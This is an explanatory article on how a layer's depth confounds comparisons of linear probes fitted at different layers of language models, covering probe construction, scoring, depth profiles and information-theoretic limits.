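# Depth as a confound when comparing linear probes from different layers of a language model

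## What is a depth confound in a comparison of probes?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as deception or sentiment, from a language model's internal activity. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can fit a probe at any of them, so every probing study needs a rule for choosing a layer. A comparison of two rules has a depth confound when they pick layers at different depths, because depth alone could explain a difference in the probes' scores. Suppose a new rule picks a later layer than an old rule does, and its probe scores better. The new rule may have picked a layer that is better for some reason other than its depth, or probes at later layers may score better in that model however the layer is chosen. Researchers can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of depth using these two scores alone.

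### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.

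A language model passes its input through a series of layers to make a prediction. A mid-sized model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at that position, called the residual stream. The numbers in this vector at a given point in the model are the activations, and each position has several hundred to several thousand of them. Here, "layer" means the whole block of both parts, and a layer's activations are those in the residual stream just after it. Relative depth is the layer's index divided by the number of layers, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50%.

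The exact point where activations are read affects the comparison. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that, for the common GPT-NeoX family of models, the standard software returns the residual stream after every layer except the last, where it returns a rescaled version. Anyone who uses that software to compare a middle layer with the last one is comparing two different quantities, and the output includes no warning about this.

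### From contrastive pairs to a probe

Researchers usually build a probe from contrastive pairs, which are matched texts, one expressing the concept and one not. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built their pairs for deception from 306 true facts. They cut the last five words off each fact, leaving text such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and presented the result twice as an assistant's reply, once under an instruction calling the assistant honest and once under an instruction calling it deceptive. They read activations only from the reply, which is identical in both versions. One instruction contains the word "deceptive", so a probe that used activations from the instructions could tell the two versions apart by detecting that word.

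The simplest probe needs no training at all. Take the average activation over the texts that express the concept, m₊, and the average over those that do not, m₋, both at the same layer. The difference-of-means direction is the arrow from the second average to the first, scaled to length one:

u = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

The bars stand for the length of the vector. A new text with activation h gets the score h · u, which measures how far h lies along u. The subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share and keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), Bajwa and Poesio therefore used honest agreement with a user who was right for 29% of the non-sycophantic replies, so that a probe for mere agreement would score badly on them. A probe built by this subtraction is also called "mass-mean", a name from *The Geometry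 of Truth* (2023).

The common alternative is logistic regression. The probe computes a probability, p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where the sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to fit the probabilities to the labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a typical case, trains the probe for 1,000 steps on the final token's activations at one layer, using 70% of the statements for training and the other 30% for testing. The weights also form a direction, but it usually differs from the difference-of-means direction. The latter depends only on the two class averages, whereas logistic regression fits the individual examples and can adjust the direction to how the activations in each class are spread out.

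*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracies for logistic regression and another trained linear classifier. Difference-of-means probes were reasonably accurate but did worse. However, difference-of-means directions are mostly more stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions from two halves of the same English data in one model. Their agreement was 0.858 for difference of means and 0.516 for logistic regression, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Yoruba, in the same model, neither method gave directions that agreed much. A fair comparison of two layers has to use the same kind of probe at both. Otherwise, the estimator changes along with everything else that differs between the layers.

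### Two ways of scoring a probe

One way is to test how well the probe reads the concept in held-out texts, which played no part in building it. The researcher checks the probe's scores against the true labels. Accuracy is the share of texts that land on the correct side of a threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because no single threshold suits both kinds of probe. Logistic-regression scores centre on zero, unlike raw difference-of-means scores. The same problem arises between layers, whose activations can differ in scale.

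A good reading score shows that a probe can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière calls probing fundamentally correlational for this reason.

The other way of scoring is to intervene. In directional ablation the researcher removes from each activation its component along the probe's direction,

h′ = h − (h · u) u

and lets the remaining layers run on the altered activations. With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), for instance, h′ is (0, 4). The researcher then measures how far apart the two classes still are. One measure is the separation score, the distance between the two class averages divided by the spread within the classes. If it was 2.0 before the ablation and 0.8 after, the retained percentage is 40. Lower means stronger suppression, which on this way of scoring counts as a better probe.

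A concept can still be present after strong suppression. Jiang trained a small transformer to track how deeply brackets nest, removed the probe's direction at one layer, and then fitted a fresh probe to the altered activations. The fresh probe scored 1.000, the same as the original. Jiang explains this with a toy case in which a model writes the same value twice, as h = (y, y). If a probe uses the first copy, it fails once the ablation deletes that copy, but the value can still be read perfectly from the second. Whether the model's output suffers depends on which copy the later computation uses. Reading a concept and intervening on it are therefore different measurements, and depth may affect each in a different way.

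### How a layer-selection rule brings depth with it

Published rules for choosing a layer vary. Bajwa and Poesio fit a difference-of-means probe at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and take the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation on the training data. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for safer text generation, takes the layer with the highest five-fold cross-validation accuracy and breaks ties in favour of the earlier layer. Other papers fix a relative depth in advance. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses 60%, the average of the best depths across the models it tested.

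Small details in the rules for choosing a layer can change the chosen depth considerably. On deception, Bajwa and Poesio's AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and their rule chose layer 12. Jiang, who found similar ties, takes the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. A rule that took the deepest such layer would have chosen layer 20 or later on the deception data. That is deeper than layer 12 by at least a quarter of the model, though the scores are almost the same.

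A confound is a factor that varies together with the factor under test and could produce the observed difference by itself. If a school tries a new reading scheme on its ten-year-olds and keeps the old one for its eight-year-olds, the ten-year-olds will read better, but the difference could be due to age alone. Testing more children of the same two ages would not separate the effect of the scheme from the effect of age.

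Depth plays the part of age whenever one rule tends to land later than another. The problem is at its worst when the definitions force the order. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compares the peak layer, where the separation score is highest, with a "handoff layer" just past the stretch of layers around that peak. The handoff layer can never come before the peak layer. So in every one of his 493 cells (one concept tested in one model), switching from the peak rule to the handoff rule either moves the probe deeper or leaves it where it was. As simple bookkeeping, for any later rule B and earlier rule A:

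gain of B over A = effect of moving to B's depth + effect of B's criterion at that depth

The experiment measures only the left-hand side. Adding models and concepts makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't show how much each term contributes. Depth usually has an effect of its own, since depth profiles, the curves of probe score against layer, are rarely flat.

Henry identifies this problem and runs the fullest direct test of it available. He is an independent researcher working alone, and the work is a preprint. In its second version, dated 12 August 2026, he corrected one control and reversed the conclusion he had drawn from it. He states that his research programme contains no independent test of the headline comparison.

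When the layers being compared are not in a forced order, a statistical adjustment can partly control for depth. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested whether a score computed at each layer predicts how well steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the output) works there. The two might correlate only because both rise with depth. With layer index held constant, the correlation was still 0.507 over 130 data points. This is evidence that depth did not explain all of the correlation, but the adjustment removes only a straight-line effect of layer index and would miss part of an effect that rises and then falls with depth. Measuring another probe at the same depth avoids any assumption about the shape of the effect.

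### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. In a 32-layer model, rule A picks layer 14, at a relative depth of 44%, and its probe has an AUROC of 0.90. Rule B picks layer 22, at 69%, and its probe has an AUROC of 0.94, which is 0.04 higher. Both probes use the difference-of-means direction, the same contrastive pairs and the same held-out texts.

We can add a depth-matched control, which is a layer at nearly the same relative depth as layer 22 but chosen without rule B's criterion. Layer 23 works if it is chosen only because it is next to layer 22.

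Suppose layer 23 also scores 0.94. Then moving from layer 14 to this depth accounts for the whole gain of 0.04. Rule B's advice to probe at layer 22 was still sound, because that layer gives a better probe than layer 14 does, but its criterion doesn't explain the improvement. If rule B rests on a theory about what happens in the model at exactly the layer it picks, this comparison doesn't support that theory.

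Suppose instead that layer 23 scores 0.91. Depth then accounts for 0.01 of the gain and the criterion for the other 0.03, and rule B has picked a layer that beats its neighbour. One such result would be weak evidence that the criterion helps. With fifty held-out texts in each class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.9 is also about 0.03, although scoring both probes on the same texts reduces the error on their difference. The pattern would have to hold across many concepts and models.

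The control's depth was set to match rule B's choice, so a tie between them leaves open whether the choice of region matters. If rule B picks layer 22 for one concept and layer 9 for another, and the matched controls tie with it both times, the exact layer does not matter, but the region still might. Comparing rule B with a fixed relative depth, the same for every concept, would test this. If they also tie, rule B has no advantage over using a constant depth.

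The example assumes that depth alone raises the score, even when no criterion is applied. Whether it does is the first question. If so, the reason could be that a later layer holds more information about the concept, or holds the same information in a form that a linear probe can read more easily. An ablation at a later layer also leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild what it lost. The next question is what the criterion adds when depth is held fixed.

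## Do later layers give more accurate probes?

Probe accuracy rises with depth over roughly the first half of a language model, and a probe at the middle layer is almost always more accurate than one at the first layer. After that, whether accuracy keeps rising depends on the task and the model, and on many tasks probes at the final layers are less accurate than probes at the middle layers. The expectation that probes keep improving with depth comes from work on image classifiers that predates today's language models.

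### Image classifiers and BERT

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of trained image networks, including ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories. Probe error on held-out photographs was 94% after the first of ResNet-50's 16 main blocks, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose at only one step, from 76% to 77%.

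These probes predicted the same categories that the network had learned to predict. Training such a network directly pushes its last layer to make the categories linearly separable, so we should expect good probes near the end. Alain and Bengio were surprised that the improvement was so regular in the earlier layers, where there is no such pressure. A language model learns to predict the next token, so when a researcher probes it for something else, such as deception or sentiment, training doesn't guarantee that the last layer will give the most accurate probe.

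In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied BERT, a language model whose tokens can draw on the words before and after them. They used eight tasks in which a classifier labels parts of a sentence, and they measured depth in two ways. First, they gave the classifier a weighted average of all the layers, learned the weights during training, and computed the average layer under those weights. Second, they trained a series of classifiers, each using one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer added to the score.

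Both measures put the tasks in much the same order. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The measures gave different depths, though. In the 24-layer version of BERT, many tasks gained most from layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that shallow cues are enough to classify most examples in the early layers and that the harder examples need the later layers.

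This is good evidence that different tasks become readable at different depths, at least in BERT, but much weaker evidence that a later layer gives a better probe. A classifier that keeps all the earlier layers can still use them, so its score may not drop even if the newly added layer has lost information. Even so, Tenney and colleagues saw some scores drop when they added the last one or two layers, which they attributed to overfitting.

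### Nine tasks in one model

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic-regression probe at every layer of nine Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They repeated this for each of nine datasets covering facts, emotion and reasoning. The table gives the probes' AUROC at six depths in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers.

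| Task | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (STSA) | 0.744 | 0.913 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.967 | 0.984 |
| Hate speech in tweets (HateEval) | 0.814 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.914 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.799 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| True or false: city and country (Cities) | 0.472 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
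| True or false: common knowledge (CommonClaim) | 0.617 | 0.699 | 0.738 | 0.729 | 0.719 | 0.731 |
| Sarcastic headlines (Sarcasm) | 0.773 | 0.961 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.966 | 0.955 |
| True or false: assorted facts (Counterfact) | 0.491 | 0.754 | 0.894 | 0.872 | 0.832 | 0.818 |
| Is the coin still heads up? (Coinflip) | 0.525 | 0.612 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.961 | 0.900 |
| Questions that need several steps (StrategyQA) | 0.608 | 0.712 | 0.827 | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.744 |

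Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They count a probe as successful if its accuracy reaches 0.7. In one Llama model, the Cities probe has an accuracy of 0.93 a quarter of the way through the layers. The StrategyQA probe, for questions such as whether a llama could give birth twice during the Vietnam War, reaches 0.74 at the halfway point but is below 0.7 again at 83% of the depth. Accuracy at a given depth also varies with model size. At a quarter of the depth, Cities accuracy is 0.985 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 but only 0.583 in the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen, where it doesn't reach 0.975 until about halfway.

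The link between complexity and depth is partly circular, because one of the paper's criteria for calling a dataset easy is that probes do well on it at shallow or middle depth. The independent check is how accurately another model, Llama 3, answers the questions when prompted. Llama 3 scores 56% on CommonClaim, making it the third-hardest of the nine datasets, yet Jin and colleagues class it as an easy task on which probes already do well in shallow layers. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the first-layer probe for CommonClaim has an accuracy of 0.74 but an F1 score of 0.031. F1 is low when a probe misses most of the positive cases. This probe gives nearly every statement the same label, and its accuracy is high because that label is usually correct. Its AUROC of 0.617 better reflects how well it separates the two classes.

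On the STSA data, accuracy falls to 0.513 a quarter of the way through the Llama model, which is close to guessing, while the AUROC is 0.913. The probe ranks the sentences well, but its threshold is in the wrong place. The drop in accuracy therefore has little to do with what a probe can read at this depth, but the accuracy curve alone would not show that.

For Llama 2, Jin and colleagues say they read the activations at a normalisation step inside each layer, between attention and the feed-forward part, so these aren't quite residual-stream curves in the sense used here. The difference probably affects a curve's height more than its shape, but it matters for comparisons with other papers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* compares this kind of reading point with the residual stream in nine newer models. At 60% depth, probes on the normalised activations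 were 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate.

### Curves that rise to the end

Of the nine tasks in the table, STSA is the only one where probe accuracy rises at every step. The HateEval probe is also most accurate at the last layer, but its accuracy is flat from 25% to 83% of the model's depth and then jumps.

Probe accuracy rises steadily with depth more often in image models than in language models. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five image models to classify photographs from a standard collection. In four, accuracy rose through the final layers. Accuracy peaked at intermediate layers in the fifth, AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch in sequence, much as a language model predicts text. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective causes the mid-depth peak, whether the data are images or text. The results fit that conclusion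 but can't establish it, because there are only five models and they also differ in other ways.

How well the training data matches the probe's task seems to matter too. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* reports a test that probed an image model before and after further training on the probe's dataset. When that dataset was very different from the original training data, intermediate layers gave the best probes before the further training, but afterwards accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers. So Alain and Bengio's curve may be typical of a network probed for the task it was trained on, which is seldom how language models are probed.

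### Curves that level off

Curves most often level off because the probe's score is already at or near the maximum, as with IMDb and Cities. The Cities probe has a perfect AUROC from halfway through the model onward. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes similarly had near-perfect scores at ten consecutive layers.

When several layers tie for the highest possible score, the choice of "best layer" among them is arbitrary. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gives an example, although its layer-by-layer results come from a small neural network probe rather than a linear one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for detecting false answers was 14, 15 or 17 on three sets of natural-language questions. On a synthetic set it was 28, but several late layers had reached an AUROC of 1.000. A reader who saw only the chosen layers might think that the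 synthetic task needs a much deeper probe.

Probe accuracy can also level off while the error is still substantial. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used linear probes to predict how many more tokens Qwen3-4B would write while solving school mathematics problems. The average error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the model, and settled at around 80 tokens in the upper third. A probe with access to all the layers had a lower error than any single-layer probe, so the other layers supplied information that the best single layer lacked.

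*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations indicate that a mathematics problem can be solved. In most of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, AUROC peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then stayed level or fell slightly. The peak was at layer 16 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and at layer 18 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Curves that fall before the end

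The clearest falls in the table are for Coinflip, StrategyQA and Counterfact, with a milder one for Sarcasm. Gemma-7B, another of Jin and colleagues' models, has a far steeper drop on Coinflip. Each example in this dataset is a question about whether a coin is still heads up after each person in a list either flips it or doesn't. AUROC in Gemma-7B is 0.922 at 67% of the depth, 0.818 at 83% and 0.602 at the last layer, which is lower than at the first. The dataset has only 500 examples, so the individual values are noisy, but noise can't explain a drop of 0.32. Someone who probed only the last layer would conclude that Gemma-7B barely represents whether the coin is heads up.

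Skean and colleagues scored activations from every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks, which included clustering and ranking as well as classification. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer may be too specialised in predicting tokens.

That advantage may be overstated, because Skean and colleagues compare the final layer with whichever intermediate layer did best. With dozens of layers to choose from, one will often beat the final layer by luck, even if all are equally good on average. Using a fixed intermediate depth reduces this bias. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* does this on 24 classification tasks, comparing the residual stream at 60% depth with the residual stream at the end. The earlier point was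 better in eight of nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, but the differences ranged only from −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points and averaged about half a point. The 60% depth was chosen after seeing where normalised activations did best on the same tasks, so even this estimate may be slightly too high. Averaged over many ordinary classification tasks, then, probes on the final layers are only slightly less accurate. The large losses are on particular tasks, which in Jin and colleagues' data are mostly reasoning tasks and the harder factual ones.

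It is also somewhat unclear which unit of depth to use when comparing models of different sizes. Tenney and colleagues found that tasks sat at roughly the same relative depth in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found a different pattern for hallucination probes in Qwen3. At one of the two token positions it tested, the median best layer was at 68% of the depth in the 28-layer model, 69% in the 36-layer model and 83% in the 64-layer model, which is 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end. The paper therefore recommends describing the best layer by its distance from the end. The two units are interchangeable within a single model, so a control in the same model avoids the problem. The choice matters when a study takes the best relative depth from a small model and uses it as the baseline in a large one.

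### Which token the probe reads

A layer has one activation vector per token, but a probe usually takes a single vector for the whole text. Researchers either use the last token's vector or average the vectors across all tokens. This choice can completely change the early part of a depth profile.

Take two sentences, "The film was wonderful." and "The film was terrible.", and suppose that each word and the full stop is one token. Before the first layer, each token has a fixed vector called its embedding, which depends only on the token itself. The average over the five tokens differs between the two sentences by

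(e_wonderful − e_terrible) / 5

where e stands for an embedding. A linear probe can use this difference straight away. The last token, however, is a full stop in both sentences, so the difference between the two last-token vectors is exactly zero. A last-token probe has to be at chance at this point. It can only improve once the attention parts of the layers have carried information from the adjective to the full stop.

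The blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) describes probes on Gemma 3 1B that used an average over tokens. The probes separated positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates with 100% accuracy on the embeddings, before any layer had run, even though the test adjectives never appeared in the probes' training data. Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on "wonderful" also works on "glorious".

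Averaging doesn't always make probes accurate this early. Leung built a second set of sentences in which half of the adjectives were negated, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor the "not" is enough to determine the label. Accuracy was exactly 50% on the embeddings, 88% after five layers, and 100% from the eighth of the model's 26 layers onward. The test set had only 64 sentences, all from templates, so the layer numbers are only rough, but the difference between the two sets at the embeddings is what their construction would predict.

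The early part of a curve therefore depends on whether single words reveal the answer and whether the probe's input vector includes those words. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built test data in which the first can be true without the second. Their jailbreak examples come in pairs, one with a harmful request and one with a harmless request, that share the same surrounding text and end with the same refusal by the assistant. An average over tokens includes the words that differ, but the final words are identical.

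Wu and Wei also built pairs of true and false statements in which each false statement contains an answer that is true of someone else, so no single word settles whether the statement is true. Token position can also affect the later part of a curve. On one set of trivia questions, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* reports a median best depth of 58% at one token position and 68% at the other.

When comparing layer-selection rules, the apparent benefit of depth therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of probe and task. A rule that picks very early layers can do much worse with last-token probes just because the information hasn't reached that token yet. The same rule might lose no accuracy if the probes use activations averaged across tokens and single words are enough to identify the label.

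### The range in which later is better

Jin and colleagues' AUROC values for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on nine tasks each, give a rough idea of the range. AUROC is higher at the halfway point than at the first layer in all 18 cases. From the halfway point to the last layer, it falls in 11, rises in 6 and stays the same in 1. A few of these changes are tiny, but the falls are generally bigger than the rises.

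Moving from 50% to 67% of the depth raises the AUROC in Gemma-7B by 0.093 on StrategyQA and 0.078 on Coinflip, but lowers it in Llama-2-7B by 0.022 and 0.011. The best layers in the 2026 sweeps of hallucination probes also vary widely, from about 40% to 90% of the depth. It is therefore safe to assume that later layers give more accurate probes up to about the middle of a model, and for some tasks and models up to about 80% of the depth. This is a poor assumption for the last fifth, except on tasks like sentiment where probe accuracy stays high or keeps rising.

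A depth confound can therefore make a rule look better or worse than it is. A rule with a worthless criterion will probably still improve the score if it moves the probe from 20% to 50% of the depth. Moving the probe from 70% to the last layer may lower the score by more than a good criterion raises it. No standard correction for depth would work for both cases, or even for the same change in depth in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. A study has to measure the effect of depth in the same model, on the same concept and at the same token position as the rule it tests.

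## Does a later layer contain more information, or is it only easier to read?

Across all tokens, the activations at a later layer can't contain more information about the text than those at an earlier layer, because the model computes the later ones from the earlier ones. A single token's activation can contain more, since attention brings in information from other tokens. But a better probe score at a later layer often means only that the same information is now in a form a linear probe can read. The phrase "later layers carry more processed information" is ambiguous, because it can mean either that later layers contain more information or that the information has been processed more.

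### What the data processing inequality rules out

Information theory measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let Y be the label a probe predicts, such as "honest" or "deceptive", and let Z be whatever the probe reads. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at Z, which is one bit if the two labels are equally common. H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information, or Shannon information, is the difference:

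I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

This definition assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. The data processing inequality states that no computation on Z can increase I(Y; Z). Write X for the text and A₁, A₂ and so on for the activations at each layer, at all token positions. The model computes A₂ from A₁ using fixed parameters, without looking at the text again, so

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; A₁) ≥ I(Y; A₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; A_last)

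In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the inequality to BERT, assuming that no two sentences produce the same activations. An ideal reader could then recover the sentence from its activations, so BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. We would therefore learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

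Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, on labelling parts of speech in eleven languages. The probes were deep neural networks, each the best of 50 attempts. In theory, BERT's activation for a word can't be less informative than the word itself. Yet the estimated information about part of speech was lower for BERT than for fastText in six languages, by as much as 4.2% of the labels' entropy in Turkish. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning to map activations to labels from finite data. So even a powerful probe's score partly measures how hard the information is to extract.

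For models that generate text, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts produce different activations at the last token, and that training preserves this property. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions for a proof of this kind. The prompt is therefore recoverable in principle, even from the final layer, though computing it efficiently is hard. These results assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a few prompts might become indistinguishable in practice.

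If the result carries over to Gemma-7B, the model's last layer would still contain the answer to the coin-flip task, and its probe scores would drop steeply because the answer is no longer in a form that a linear probe can use.

### How one token's activation gains information

The inequality applies to all the positions together, but a probe usually reads only one. In a left-to-right model, the activation of token t at one layer depends on the activations of tokens 1 to t at the previous layer, not only on token t's own.

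The two film reviews from earlier differ only in the adjective, "wonderful" or "terrible", and both end in a full stop. At the embeddings, the adjective has one bit of information about the sentiment and the full stop has none. After attention copies information from the adjective to the full stop, the full stop can have one bit too. All positions together have one bit throughout, which is consistent with the inequality.

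An average over tokens can also contain more information at a later layer. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their average embeddings are identical in a model whose embeddings don't depend on position or capitalization. In later layers, attention has made each token's activation depend on the tokens before it, so the averages differ and a probe can distinguish who bit whom.

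This gain has a limit. Once a token's activation determines all the text up to that token, later layers can't add information, so any further rise in probe accuracy must have another cause. Researchers can't easily tell when a model reaches this limit, because the test would need a probe that could extract all the information in an activation.

How much a single-position probe misses depends on where the model puts the information. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy at its best layer. At the same layer, a probe with its own attention mechanism, which could draw on the whole sequence, reached 87.98%. The attention probe is also more flexible, so access to more tokens may not explain the whole gap. The paper attributes the gap to the model updating its answer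 at particular tokens rather than maintaining it at every token. Someone using only the linear probe might have concluded that this layer contained almost no information about the answer.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a reader with limited computing power instead of an ideal reader. In their example, an intercepted, encrypted message has as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted version, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. The decrypted version is far more useful to anyone without that power.

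To define usable information, first choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input z and outputs a probability for every label. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach:

H_V(Y | Z) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](y)

The usable information is the amount by which seeing Z reduces it:

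I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | Z)

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, which predictors can approach without reaching.) If V contains every possible function, the measure equals Shannon information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures how much information a linear probe can extract from a layer, and computation can increase that amount.

Suppose a layer has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label Y is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The features determine the label, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it. A logistic-regression probe computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and turns it into a probability.

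| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b |

A good probe needs high scores in the middle two rows and low scores in the other two. But the middle two scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the other two, whatever the weights. The probe minimizes log loss by predicting 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. The AUROC is 0.5 with any weights.

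Suppose the next layer's feed-forward part computes r = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both features are 1, and adds it to the residual stream in its own direction. The label is then x₁ + x₂ − 2r, which is linear in the three features. A linear probe can now recover as close to one full bit about the label as we like, although the Shannon information was already one bit before this layer and is still one bit after it.

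Leung's experiment on Gemma 3 1B gave a very similar result with sentences that negated half of the adjectives. Whether such a sentence is positive depends on the adjective and the "not" in the same XOR pattern. The average of the embeddings reveals which words are present, so it contained the answer from the start. A linear probe could use that information only after several layers, so the whole improvement was in how usable the information was.

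Xu and colleagues describe usable information as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, says there is no violation, because a transformation creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions agree on the facts. The inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, which is a different quantity from usable information. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures usable information to follow what the prompt contributes through the layers of several models, including the Llama series.

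Usable information also depends on the reader. The model's output step is a linear reader, like a linear probe, but it has different weights. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, took an activation from early in the training of Pythia-1B, after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The output weights from that point in training favoured "is", but the weights from the end of training, applied to the same activation, favoured the correct "are". Linear probes could decode the subject's number before the model's own output expressed it. A high probe score at a layer therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the model reads the layer in the same way.

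A better score at a later layer can therefore come from new information reaching the token, or from computation that has made information already there linearly decodable. The probe may also be using something other than the concept, such as the identity of a word, that is easier to decode at the later layer. Researchers have designed several controls to detect this.

### Control tasks and selectivity

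A probe has its own parameters and can learn a task by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn this way. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels. If "cat" was assigned "verb", every "cat" in the data was labelled a verb. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only learn them by identifying the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

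Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, an older language model with an embedding layer and two further layers. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on layer 1 (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that because layer 1 is closer to the embeddings, a probe there can more easily identify the word and use that to predict its part of speech.

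Layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't show that it has more information about parts of speech. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control-task scores of 71.2% on layer 1 and 65.2% on layer 2, so layer 2 is more selective only because its control score is lower. The 0.6-point difference in part-of-speech accuracy is too small to rank the layers, since the same probe's ability to identify words differs between them by ten times as much.

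Hewitt and Liang's results contain an exception to their claim that layer 2 was more selective with every probe on both tasks. When the task was to predict which word another word depends on, the simpler of the two probes had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

Pimentel and colleagues object to the control task. The best probe for it is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation when it plays a key role in knowing a language. They would always use the most accurate probe. That advice makes sense for estimating Shannon information, but less sense for choosing between layers, because we already know that the later layer as a whole can't contain more Shannon information than the earlier one.

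Recent papers have used selectivity with mixed results. It was useful in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which trained small neural-network probes on six models. On a task about the colours of objects, the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in every model, but the control probes did about as well or better, so the paper rejected all six results. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which follows probes through training, selectivity added little on many tasks because its curve was almost the raw-score curve shifted by a constant. On two tasks about sentence structure, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint because those properties depend more on context than on the word, which made the memorised labels easier to decode than the true ones.

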